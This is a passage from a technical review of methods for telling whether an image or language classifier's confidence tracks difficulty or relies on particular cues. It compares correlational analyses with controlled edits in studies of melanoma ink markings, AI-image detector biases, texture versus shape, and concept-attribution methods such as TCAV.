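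People and models agree less well about which problems are hard. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave eight language models 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. The Spearman correlation between the share of models that failed a problem and its human-derived difficulty was 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC. A researcher who controls for one kind of difficulty may therefore leave much of the other uncontrolled.

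### When the measure contains the answer

The most convenient measure of difficulty is often the studied model's own performance, but this makes the argument circular. A common choice is the *loss*, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's score for the true class. When the model answers correctly, $p$ is also its confidence score. Among correct answers, ranking inputs by loss therefore exactly reverses their ranking by confidence, and the Spearman correlation between the two is −1 whatever the inputs are like. Some of the difficulty scores that Kwok and colleagues list even include the model's confidence itself.

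Defining difficulty using only whether the model was right or wrong is less obviously circular, but it can still distort results. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, called an image "easy" if people and the model both classified it correctly, "medium" if only the model was wrong, and "difficult" if people were wrong. On a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 human labels per image, they compared human uncertainty with six estimates of model uncertainty. For five of the six, the correlation was about 0.2 on easy images and 0.2 to 0.3 on difficult ones, but none of the six correlations exceeded 0.05 on medium images. Because the medium group consists entirely of the model's mistakes, the drop may reflect how the images were selected rather than their moderate difficulty.

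Bao and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the model under study. To analyse one model's confidence, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the *other* models that got it wrong:

$$\widehat{D}_{-m}(p) = \frac{1}{|M|-1} \sum_{j \in M,\, j \neq m} \mathbf{1}[\text{model } j \text{ answers } p \text{ wrongly}].$$

Here $M$ is the set of models and $m$ is the one under study. The result still depends on which other models the researcher includes. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.849 on E2H-AMC but only 0.519 on HARP.

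### How closely confidence follows difficulty

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Angular Visual Hardness*, compared a ResNet-50 network's scores with human selection frequency on 29,987 ImageNet photos. A photo's selection frequency is the fraction of people who pick it as an example of its class. The Spearman correlation was 0.325. The model's score here is a class score, the probability of the true class, although Chen and colleagues call it "confidence". The correlation with the confidence score could therefore be quite different.

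The correlation was weaker among photos with similar selection frequencies, ranging from 0.192 in the hardest fifth of the scale to 0.056 in the easiest. Some weakening is expected because the photos within each fifth differ less in difficulty. The figures contradict the paper's text, which describes the correlation as weaker for harder images.

The study also suggests why the overall correlation isn't higher. A network turns an image into a long list of numbers, its *feature vector*, and compares the vector's direction with a direction for each class. The angles mostly determine which class the network picks. The vector's length multiplies the logits, so a longer vector, much like a lower temperature, makes the network more confident in the same answer. Chen and colleagues found that human selection frequency had a correlation of 0.36 with a measure based on the angles, but only 0.0017 with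 length. Some of the variation in confidence therefore seems to have little to do with what people find hard.

Mendes and colleagues found a less consistent relationship. The highest Pearson correlation between human and model uncertainty was 0.24 on the CIFAR-10 images with 50 labels each, 0.005 on another set of CIFAR images, and 0.35 on ImageNet photos with added noise. They conclude that there is no clear correlation. This fits the second dataset but understates the results on the other two, where the correlations were weak but statistically significant.

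The second dataset had only about four to six human judgements per image. If 10% of people would mislabel an image, five people will all label it correctly 59% of the time, and the image will look perfectly easy. This could hide a real correlation. But the small number of judgements can't be the whole explanation, because the noisy ImageNet photos had equally few and gave the highest correlation. The added noise probably raised the correlation by widening the range of difficulty.

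In language models, the answer depends heavily on which signal stands in for confidence. Bao and colleagues compared several, including these four:

- *Inconsistency* is how often a model's answers differ across seven rewordings of the same problem, such as a dialogue or a Chinese translation.
- *Semantic entropy* is how varied the answers are when the model attempts the original problem seven times.
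- *Solution length* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model generates.
- *Token entropy* is how spread out the model's probabilities are over possible next tokens, averaged over the solution.

For example, Qwen3-8B correctly solved a problem about complex numbers that three quarters of the models got wrong. On the seven rewordings, it chose option E twice and option A three times, and gave no usable answer to the other two. Only 4 of the 21 possible pairs of answers matched, so its inconsistency was 17/21, or 0.81.

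The Spearman correlations with difficulty were as follows, with the last two columns combining both collections:

| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.486 | 0.179 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 | 0.138 |
| Solution length | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 0.211 |
| Token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 | 0.164 |

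The first three signals tracked difficulty well among problems the model solved, but much less well among those it got wrong, possibly because models mostly fail on hard problems, so difficulty varies less in that group. Token entropy, the closest of the four to a classifier's confidence score, correlated weakly with difficulty in both groups.

These figures help to judge how much of a correlation difficulty could explain. If noise doesn't affect the score and difficulty is the only link between them, the correlation between noise and score is the product of two others:

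$$r_{NS} = r_{ND} \times r_{DS}.$$

Here $r_{ND}$ is the correlation between noise and difficulty, and $r_{DS}$ is the correlation between difficulty and score. If $r_{DS}$ is 0.325, as in Chen and colleagues' study, and $r_{ND}$ is 0.5, difficulty would produce a correlation of about 0.16. That is enough to explain many published correlations, though not one of 0.5. But random error in measuring difficulty lowers the estimates of both $r_{ND}$ and $r_{DS}$, so the true contribution of difficulty could be larger.

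### Image statistics and the order of learning

In *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021), Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues studied whether simple image statistics predict which images networks learn first. They trained five networks on each of several datasets. After each pass through the training images, they measured *agreement*, the number of images that all five networks classified correctly divided by the number that at least one classified correctly. They then averaged the image statistics over the images that all five had classified correctly.

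On Pascal, a collection of everyday scenes, agreement had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the images' average entropy, a measure of how much pixel brightness varies within small patches. The networks learned low-entropy images before high-entropy ones. They also tended to start with images that had fewer objects, larger objects and shorter human search times, as one would expect if cluttered images are harder.

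The correlation of 0.88 compares averages across epochs instead of individual images, so it can be high even if simplicity barely predicts which images are learned. Suppose half of the images are simple and half are complex, and that at three points in training the networks have learned 20%, 50% and 80% of them. If complex images make up 48%, 49% and 50% of those learned, the correlation between the two sets of percentages is exactly 1. Yet at the first point the networks have learned 20.8% of the simple images and 19.2% of the complex ones, so the correlation across individual images between being simple and being learned is only 0.02.

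Whether the networks learned low- or high-entropy images first also depended on the dataset. On KTH-TIPS2b, a collection of close-up photos of materials, they learned *higher*-entropy images first. The same was true on ImageNet, though the changes were small. One plausible reason is that fine detail helps in recognising a texture, whereas in a street scene it mostly comes from the background. Researchers therefore can't assume that higher-entropy images are harder without checking the dataset.

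In an appendix, Pliushch and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in too many ways to explain why a correlation appears or what determines its direction. They suggest generating images with chosen statistics so that researchers can vary one factor at a time. Their study concerns the order of learning, not confidence, so it supports only one part of the difficulty explanation, the link between image statistics and difficulty.

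### Image quality and a causal argument

If difficulty links image damage to a network's performance, a program that scores image quality should predict which images the network gets wrong. Drenkow and Unberath tested this on corrupted ImageNet photos, using four quality measures to predict whether each of three networks would classify each image correctly. The AUC ranged from 0.477 to 0.599, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

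One of the four measures, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Noise increases these differences and blur reduces them, but both make images harder to recognise. In a dataset with both, these opposite effects can cancel, which may be why this measure's AUC was never above 0.500. It might do much better on blur alone.

In the causal diagram described earlier, the image $X$ determines both the quality score $Q$ and the network's correctness $M$, so $Q$ and $M$ are independent once the image is fixed. Drenkow and Unberath take this to suggest that, without further assumptions, ordinary quality scores should not predict performance.

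The independence is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Any covariance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(Q, M) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(Q, M \mid X)] + \text{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid X],\, \mathbb{E}[M \mid X]).$$

The first part, the average covariance with the image held fixed, is zero because a single image has only one quality score and one outcome. The second part is the covariance across images, which the diagram does not restrict. For example, suppose $Q$ is the average brightness of a photo and a network is right exactly when it is above 0.5. $Q$ and $M$ are still independent given the image, but $Q$ predicts $M$ perfectly.

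Drenkow and Unberath acknowledge that their diagram doesn't rule out a relationship. They argue that features used by both the quality score and the network would make $Q$ and $M$ dependent even given the image. But this can't happen if, as they assume, both are deterministic functions of their inputs, because fixing the image also fixes those features. Their measurements remain good evidence that these four scores predict correctness poorly on this mix of corruptions, but they don't support a general rule that quality and performance are unrelated.

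### Untrained networks as a baseline

A correlation can also come from a network's architecture, before it has learned anything. A simple check is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy with random weights. If the correlation is just as strong there, it can't be evidence of something the network learned.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* includes such a comparison. It studies models that estimate how probable an image is, not classifiers, but the same reasoning applies. Trained models of several kinds assigned higher density to simpler CIFAR-10 images. For four of the models, including the image generators iGPT and PixelCNN++, density rankings correlated positively with rankings by a measure of simplicity. The paper also compared the density rankings from trained models with those from untrained copies. The Spearman correlation between the two was only 0.03 for iGPT and 0.02 for PixelCNN++,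 so their preference for simple images appeared during training. It was 0.48 for Glow, a third generator, which suggests that the architecture accounts for part of Glow's preference.

Even when iGPT was trained on a single complex image, its ranking of the test images had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the fully trained model's ranking. Training can therefore produce a preference for simple inputs that doesn't reflect what was common in the training data.

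*Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) gives an example closer to classification. Gestalt closure is the tendency to see a complete shape when parts of its outline are missing. The trained network showed this effect, but an untrained copy showed a weaker one. The difference between the two is a better estimate of what training added than the trained network's effect alone.

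A single untrained network is a poor baseline for a classifier. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) tested ten randomly initialised copies of ResNet-50 on a task with 16 classes. Their accuracy was 6.2%, which is chance, and each copy's predictions were concentrated in one category, which differed from copy to copy. Because this bias is arbitrary, researchers should average the correlation over many copies and report how much it varies.

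However, comparing the trained classifier with an untrained one can't rule out difficulty. An untrained classifier performs at chance on both easy and hard inputs, so if difficulty causes a correlation between confidence and an input property, that correlation would normally appear only after training, as it would if the model had learned to rely on the property.

### What controlling for difficulty achieves

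The most direct response is to compare inputs of similar difficulty. Whether this helps depends on whether the measure of difficulty includes the effect of the property under study.

Suppose half the photos in a dataset show easy subjects and half show hard ones, and that 80% of the photos of hard subjects and 20% of the photos of easy subjects are noisy. The classifier's confidence is 0.95 for a clean photo of an easy subject. A hard subject and noise each lower confidence by 0.10 and add one point to the photo's total difficulty, which runs from 0 to 2.

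| What the researcher holds fixed | Estimated effect of noise |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.16 |
| Difficulty of the subject | −0.10 |
| Difficulty of the finished photo | 0.00 |

Noise lowers confidence by making the photo harder, so difficulty is a mediator here as well as a confounder. Holding the subject's difficulty fixed removes the confounding and gives the right answer, but holding the finished photo's difficulty fixed removes the effect of noise. Only photos with one point of difficulty include both noisy and clean examples. At that level, noisy photos of easy subjects are compared with clean photos of hard ones, and both have a confidence of 0.85, so noise appears to have no effect.

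The error can also go in the opposite direction. A second classifier might be unaffected by noise, even though noise makes photos harder to classify in general. Among photos with one point of difficulty, this classifier's confidence is 0.95 on the noisy ones and 0.85 on the clean ones, so noise appears to raise confidence by 0.10.

It is therefore safest to measure how difficult the input was before the property changed it. Drenkow and Unberath's data allow this, because each photo comes in a clean version and 75 corrupted ones. In one analysis, they predicted correctness separately for each photo, so only the corruption varied and the content stayed fixed. Natural inputs rarely come with a clean version, but the subject or class of a photo can serve as a rough substitute, since it doesn't depend on the noise.

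Controlling for a rough measure of difficulty removes only part of the confounding. Suppose difficulty has a correlation of 0.6 with noise and −0.8 with confidence, and noise has no effect on confidence. The raw correlation between noise and confidence is −0.48. Controlling for true difficulty would reduce it to zero, but controlling for a measure that has a correlation of only 0.7 with true difficulty leaves −0.33. A correlation that remains after adjustment may just mean that the measure of difficulty was poor.

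Difficulty scores are often skewed, so a rank version of partial correlation can be useful. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) uses this method, which replaces each variable with its rank before removing the linear effect of the third variable. Ranking makes the result less sensitive to extreme values, but it doesn't help with a noisy measure or an unsuitable control.

Using other models' errors as a control has another drawback, because those models may rely on the same properties as the studied model. Drenkow and Unberath used one network's confidence to predict whether another network would classify a corrupted image correctly. Across six pairings the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.80, not far below the 0.81 to 0.85 they got from a network's own confidence. This may be partly because some photos are hard for any observer and partly because the networks are sensitive to the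 same kinds of damage. Controlling for other models' errors removes both effects, so it tests whether the studied model responds to a property more than other models do, rather than whether it relies on the property at all.

Human measures of difficulty are often better when researchers suspect a cue that many models share. If most classifiers use grass to recognise cows, a cow on a beach is hard for all of them, and controlling for their errors will hide the studied model's reliance on grass. People recognise the cow in either place, so controlling for human disagreement leaves the effect visible. Blur makes photos harder for people too, so a human measure will hide part of its effect unless people judged the photos before they were blurred.

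## Changing one property and watching the score

Controls like these approximate a comparison that researchers can often make directly, between an input and the same input with one property changed. For example, doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. If inked moles get higher melanoma scores, the ink may be raising the scores, or doctors may be marking the more dangerous moles. Winkler, Fink and colleagues separated the two explanations by photographing the same 130 moles with and without ink (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019).

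A neural network approved as a medical device in Europe classified the photos. It wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles as melanoma when there was no ink around them, and 58 when there was. It caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it.

Winkler and colleagues photographed the same moles with and without ink, so differences between moles can't explain the result. The ink acted as a cue for melanoma. The small drop in AUC, from 0.969 to 0.922, understates the effect because AUC depends on the order of the scores and the ink raised scores in general. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the network learned the cue because ink was more common on the melanomas among its roughly 120,000 training photos, but photographing moles twice can't show how the network learned it.

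### Measuring the shift in both classes

BIAS-ID, the framework by Ricker and colleagues, turns this kind of comparison into a general procedure for detectors of AI-generated images. Let $C(x)$ be the probability that a detector gives to image $x$ being generated, and let $x^{(l)}$ be the same image after a transformation at level $l$, such as JPEG compression at quality 80. In symbols, the score shift is

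$$d_l(x) = C(x^{(l)}) - C(x).$$

The researchers average this separately over real and generated images. For $n$ real images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the mean shift is

$$R_l = \frac{d_l(x_1) + \dots + d_l(x_n)}{n},$$

and $G_l$ is the same average for the generated images. Shifts that cancel, so that $R_l + G_l$ is close to zero, count as a loss of evidence, and shifts that don't cancel count as bias. To summarise a detector's behaviour over $k$ levels, the researchers average the size of this sum and call the result the aggregated transformation sensitivity, or ATS:

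$$\text{ATS} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l} |R_l + G_l|.$$

The absolute value matters because a detector's scores might shift towards "real" under light compression and towards "generated" under heavy compression, and these shifts would offset each other in a plain average.

ATS can reach 2, but only if the detector gives every original image the same extreme score. For a detector that correctly scores real images 0 and generated images 1, the maximum is 1, so a value near 1 is very large.

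To see whether the method finds a bias that is known to be there, Ricker and colleagues trained three detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX. Each detector was a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a widely used network that turns images into lists of features. Only the compression history of the training images differed. The researchers then compressed held-out images to a range of JPEG qualities:

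| Training images | Mean shift, real | Mean shift, generated | Overall ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random qualities | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only generated images compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

The method identified all three detectors correctly. The first detector's scores changed noticeably only at the lowest quality, where the scores of the two classes moved towards each other. The second had learned that compression means "real", and compressing any image lowered its score. The third had learned the opposite.

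The shifts also show how poorly the second detector performed on uncompressed real photographs. A score can't fall below 0, so a mean fall of 0.489 implies that these photographs started with a mean score of at least 0.489. They had no compression artefacts, and in the training data only generated images had lacked such artefacts.

An ordinary robustness test, which compresses every test image and records accuracy, would have given similar results for the two biased detectors even though they err in opposite directions. Such biases also arise by accident. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) found that detectors trained on *GenImage*, a standard training dataset in this field, had learned from JPEG compression and image size.

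### Six published detectors

Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors on 1,000 uncompressed photographs and on images that various generators had made from descriptions of those photographs. They left out the images from one generator, Firefly, because the files were PNGs but the images had already been through JPEG compression. The results for JPEG were as follows:

| Detector | Mean shift, real | Mean shift, generated | Overall ATS |
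|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | +0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

AIDE behaved much like the detector with the planted bias towards "real". Saving images at JPEG quality 90, a change people can rarely see, cut AIDE's mean score for generated images from 0.80 to 0.14. But its accuracy and AUC improved on average under compression. It had given untouched photographs a mean score of 0.64, so shifting scores towards "real" corrected many of its mistakes. A researcher who looked only at performance would have concluded that compression helps AIDE.

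Ricker and colleagues describe both AIDE and SPAI as detectors whose scores fall with compression. For SPAI, the table supports this only on generated images, since its average score on real images rose.

RINE's two averages cancel almost exactly, but its ATS is 0.150 because the shifts don't cancel at individual quality levels. At quality 90, its scores for generated images fell by 0.25 while its scores for real images stayed the same. At quality 10, its scores for real images rose by 0.31 and its scores for generated images fell by only 0.13.

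The researchers also tried WebP compression, enlarging, shrinking, rotating and removing colour. Every detector was affected by at least one of these changes. The most extreme case was SPAI, whose mean score for generated images dropped from 0.87 to almost zero when colour was removed. Removing colour hardly changed the scores of B-Free, which its designers had trained specifically to avoid such biases, but rotating the images by 90 degrees raised its mean score for real photographs from 0.02 to 0.34.

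Because each image is compared with its own copy, the method needs fairly few images. With 500 images per generator, the estimates were close to those from 1,000. Even 50 were enough to show that AIDE was far more biased than the rest.

### When shifts fail to cancel without a cue

The rule assumes that lost evidence moves the two classes by equal amounts in opposite directions. This depends on where the scores start. Suppose a degradation moves every score a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to 0.5. If the original mean scores are $r$ for real images and $f$ for generated ones, the two mean shifts add up to

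$$\lambda(0.5 - r) + \lambda(0.5 - f) = \lambda(1 - r - f).$$

This is zero only if $r$ and $f$ lie at equal distances on either side of 0.5.

UnivFD's mean scores on the uncompressed images were 0.07 for real and 0.34 for generated. At JPEG quality 10 they rose by 0.38 and 0.14, to 0.45 and 0.48. Ricker and colleagues' rule counts this as a strong bias towards "generated", but each mean had simply moved about 88% of the way to 0.5. For a move of that size, the formula predicts that the two rises add up to 0.52, which matches the measured value. The AUC at this level was 0.52, which also suggests that compression had left hardly any evidence for the detector to use. At quality 90 the mean for generated images fell to 0.22, further from 0.5, so a general shift towards 0.5 can't explain that change.

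The limits at 0 and 1 cause a related problem. The following invented detectors show it, using the log-odds scale from the discussion of saturation:

| Change | Log-odds, real image | Log-odds, generated image | Score shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the evidence lost | −8 to −4 | 2 to 1 | +0.018 and −0.150 | −0.132 |
| Cue for "generated" added | −8 to −4 | 8 to 12 | +0.018 and 0.000 | +0.018 |

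In the first row, the change halves the evidence in both classes and adds no cue. The real image's score starts so close to 0 that it hardly moves, and the sum looks like a bias towards "real" about as large as UnivFD's overall ATS. In the second row, a strong cue adds 4 to the log-odds of both images, but both scores are so close to the limits that the detector looks unbiased.

Adding the shifts in log-odds instead wouldn't solve this, since in the first row they come to +4 and −1. A better check is to plot each image's log-odds after the edit against its log-odds before, and fit a straight line:

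$$\text{log-odds after} = a \times \text{log-odds before} + b.$$

A slope $a$ below 1 indicates lost evidence, and an intercept $b$ away from zero indicates a cue. The first row's line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, and the second row's has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 4. Like the original rule, this interpretation assumes that a detector with no evidence returns 0.5.

### The shape of the response

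Averaging the score over edit levels can also hide how it changes as the edit gets stronger. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, plotted this *dose-response curve* for WebP, a compressed image format common on websites. They compressed 500 images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 at increasing strengths and recorded the scores of three detectors.

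Two of the detectors had trained on real images that contained WebP artefacts. They correctly gave the clean generated images high scores, but the scores dropped steeply as compression increased. The researchers concluded that these detectors had learned to associate WebP artefacts with real images.

A test on generated images alone can't establish this, because scores would also fall if compression erased the generator's traces. The third detector provides better evidence. It was trained on abstract patterns made by short graphics programs, so the researchers fully controlled the images' compression history, and its scores were much steadier. Some usable traces therefore survive WebP compression. The first two detectors may still have relied on more fragile traces than the third.

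The evidence that a detector relies on a cue is stronger for image size, because Sundara Rajan and colleagues tested both real and generated images. One CLIP-based detector was trained on generated images that were all 256 pixels square and on real images of many sizes, which its designers had resized to match. When the researchers shrank their test images to 256 pixels square, the share that this detector labelled "generated" fell from 46% to 16% for real images and from 70% to 30% for generated ones.

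They also tested the proposed cause by removing it. They took another detector whose real and generated training images differed in size, kept the training recipe, and replaced the generated images with near-copies of the real ones. They made each copy by passing a real image through the part of a generator that compresses and rebuilds pictures, so the sizes matched exactly. The retrained detector was much less sensitive to resizing. Unlike the skin-marking study, this experiment shows where the reliance came from as well as that it exists.

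AIDE's response to JPEG compression shows why the shape of the curve matters when interpreting correlations. Nearly all of the drop in its scores for generated images came between no compression and quality 90. Over most of the remaining range, the mean score rose gradually from 0.14 to about 0.3 as compression got heavier. A researcher with ordinary JPEG files but no uncompressed originals could therefore find that heavier compression goes with higher scores.

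### Texture or shape

Editing experiments don't always agree, even about which of two properties matters more. An influential 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues suggested that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people use shape. The experiment used a *cue-conflict* design, in which a program combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people tended to name the one that supplied the shape.

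Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in these images also included colour and small pieces of shape, and that it covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage with networks that add up evidence from the whole image. Participants answered by clicking icons of each object's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

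Their own experiment removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photos in 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photo into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges reduced texture, and converting to grayscale removed colour. They tested 12 networks and 20 people, who saw each photo for a fifth of a second. Relative accuracy is accuracy on the altered photos divided by accuracy on the originals:

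| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance.

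The comparison is uneven because the edits differed in strength. By the researchers' measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced the networks' accuracy more. The conclusion also depends on how texture is distinguished from local shape. If "shape" means the outline of the whole object, the basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy from reduced texture than from disrupted shape. Both experiments are consistent with a network that uses small-scale structure more than overall outline.

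A cue-conflict test measures which property determines the prediction when two conflict, while a suppression test measures how much performance depends on one property when the others remain. Suppose texture contributes 4 to the log-odds of the correct class and shape contributes 2. When they conflict, the prediction always follows texture, so the network looks entirely texture-biased. But if a researcher removes texture, shape alone is still enough for a correct prediction, so accuracy doesn't change and the network appears not to rely on texture at all.

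Recording the score would reveal reliance that accuracy does not show. The original score of 0.998 falls to 0.881 without texture and to 0.982 without shape.

Burgert and colleagues also found that the property a network relies on most depends on the task. They trained the same type of network on everyday photos, medical images and satellite pictures. The networks for everyday photos depended most on local shape, those for medical images were more sensitive to colour, and those for satellite pictures lost the most when texture was reduced. A result from convolutional networks trained on one kind of image may therefore not apply to those trained on another.

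### An agent that chooses what to edit

In all these experiments, the researchers had to decide in advance which properties to test. The agent built by Li and colleagues, which found that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks, proposes the properties itself. It is a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with tools for running a classifier, finding the images in a dataset that the classifier scores highest, and generating or editing images. Given a class such as "teddy bear", it suggests properties that might affect the score, creates images to test them, and revises its hypotheses until it reaches a conclusion.

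A second stage tests that conclusion. Another copy of the language model describes some images that should score high if the conclusion is right and others that should score low. An image generator produces the images, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, the agent uses the results to start another round. In one run, the agent first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by educational settings. Among the new images, however, those of children interacting with the bear scored highest. Most runs took two to four rounds.

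To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues built 130 models that relied on known properties. Each combined an object detector with a second model that detected a chosen property, such as a beach behind a bird, and the combined score dropped when the property was missing. A language model then compared the agent's conclusions with those of three simpler methods. When a model relied strongly on the chosen property, the language model rated the agent's conclusion closer to the truth 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no advantage.

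The agent had more trouble with redundant properties. When a model needed two properties together, such as a wooden bench and a beach, the agent identified both in four of five cases. When either property was enough, it identified both in only one of five. Li and colleagues think it stopped too soon after finding the first. But removing one property at a time would also fail here, since a wooden bench on a beach keeps its full score if only the wood or only the beach is removed. A researcher has to test all four combinations of having and lacking each property to find this kind of reliance.

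The second stage is also less controlled than an editing experiment because its high- and low-scoring groups contain different images rather than two versions of the same image. A generator prompted for a teacher in a classroom will probably add desks, children and indoor lighting, any of which might raise the score. The test is useful because it shows that the agent's description predicts scores on new images, but the result is closer to a correlation on artificial inputs than to an average effect.

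### What else an edit changes

Even a careful edit can change more than one property. Winkler and colleagues also removed the ink by cropping the inked photos closely around each mole. The network then wrongly flagged only 3 benign moles, compared with 17 in the photos without ink, so cropping must have changed something else that mattered, perhaps by removing surrounding skin or making the mole larger in the frame. A researcher who had compared only the inked and cropped photos would have attributed 55 false alarms to the ink instead of 41.

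Changing one property of a text usually means rewriting the passage, which can change other properties too, so this problem is worse for text than for images. For both, it helps to measure other properties before and after the edit, as Burgert and colleagues did, and to change the same property in a second way. A sham edit can also help. For example, drawing around moles in a different colour would show whether the network responds to violet ink in particular or to any mark on the skin.

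Edits can also produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. Ricker and colleagues suggest this is why three detectors reacted more strongly to WebP than to JPEG. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, shuffling a photo creates straight edges between the pieces, which may confuse a network regardless of the lost shape. Networks are now often trained on deliberately damaged images, so a network might cope better with shuffled photos simply because it is used to damage. A change in score still counts as reliance as defined here, but it may be weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary inputs.

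The strength of an edit matters for a similar reason. BIAS-ID gives every level equal weight, so JPEG quality 10 counts as much as quality 90, although few people would share an image at quality 10. Quality 10 alone accounts for about a third of UnivFD's overall ATS. The mix of levels can even change the direction of an effect. UnivFD's mean score for generated images fell by 0.12 at quality 90 and rose by 0.14 at quality 10, so the average shift is negative if most images are at quality 90 and positive if most are at quality 10. Weighting each level by how often it occurs in practice gives a more useful average.

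A property with a large effect on the score can also have only a weak correlation with it in natural inputs if the property is rare. Suppose ink in a photo raises a melanoma score by 0.30, scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, and nothing else differs between moles with and without ink. If half the photos contain ink, the correlation between ink and score is 0.50. If only 1% do, the correlation is 0.10, even though the network relies on ink just as much.

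## Correlational and causal estimates compared on the same models

A few studies have measured both a correlation and the effect of an edit on the same model. They show how far correlations can mislead, but not how often they do in ordinary use, because some of the studies deliberately built strong correlations into their data. A few of their results suggest that editing experiments can mislead too.

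### A network that ignored colour

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each image contained one red or green bar. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Because the researchers generated the images themselves, they could redraw any bar in the other colour without changing anything else. The network gave the same answer for both versions, so the average effect of colour was zero.

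TCAV, a common method for finding which concepts matter to a network, gave colour a score of 1.0, the maximum. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal activity that separates images with a concept from images without it, then counts how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class. When most red bars are horizontal, a direction that separates red from green also tends to separate horizontal from vertical. When both colours were equally common in each class, TCAV also gave colour a score of zero.

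Goyal and colleagues repeated the test with other mixes of colour and class. This time they also computed the simplest correlational estimate, the difference in mean score between red and green bars:

| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True average effect | Difference in mean score | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
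| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The difference in mean score says very little about these networks. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a share $p$ of one class and $1-p$ of the other have some property. If a model ignores the property and gives the two classes mean scores of $a$ and $b$, the difference in mean score between inputs with and without the property is

$$(2p - 1)(a - b).$$

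A perfect network that ignored colour would have $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so if the test images had the same mix as the training images, the difference in means would be 0.20 in the first row and 0.98 in the last. The measured values were 0.21 and 1.00. In the last row the network relied heavily on colour, yet its difference in means was only 0.02 above the value for a network that ignored colour.

The same overestimate appeared in three other datasets, which used coloured digits, photos of rooms with an object pasted in, and photos of celebrities. In the most balanced set of room photos, the object's true effect was 0.13, but the difference in means was 0.23. For the celebrity photos, the researchers had to estimate the effect of blonde hair with an image generator. In all 20 comparisons across the four datasets, the difference in means was larger than the causal estimate.

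The correlational estimate ranked the networks exactly as the causal estimate did in three of the four datasets, and in the fourth only one pair was out of order. The rankings probably agree because a stronger correlation in the data both inflates the difference in means and makes the network rely more on the property. The correlational estimate might therefore rank two networks incorrectly if they were trained on the same data.

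### When the edit comes from a generator

Most photos can't be redrawn the way coloured bars can, so Goyal and colleagues also trained an image generator to produce the counterfactual versions. They compared each original image with a generated copy that had the property switched, and separately compared pairs of generated images that differed only in the property.

For the bars, comparing two generated images gave more accurate estimates than comparing originals with generated copies. When the true effect was 0.58, the estimates were 0.59 and 0.30, respectively. When it was 0.39, they were 0.44 and 0.04. A generated copy differs from its original wherever the generator is imperfect, but two generated images share many of those imperfections. For the coloured digits, both comparisons gave estimates close to the true effect.

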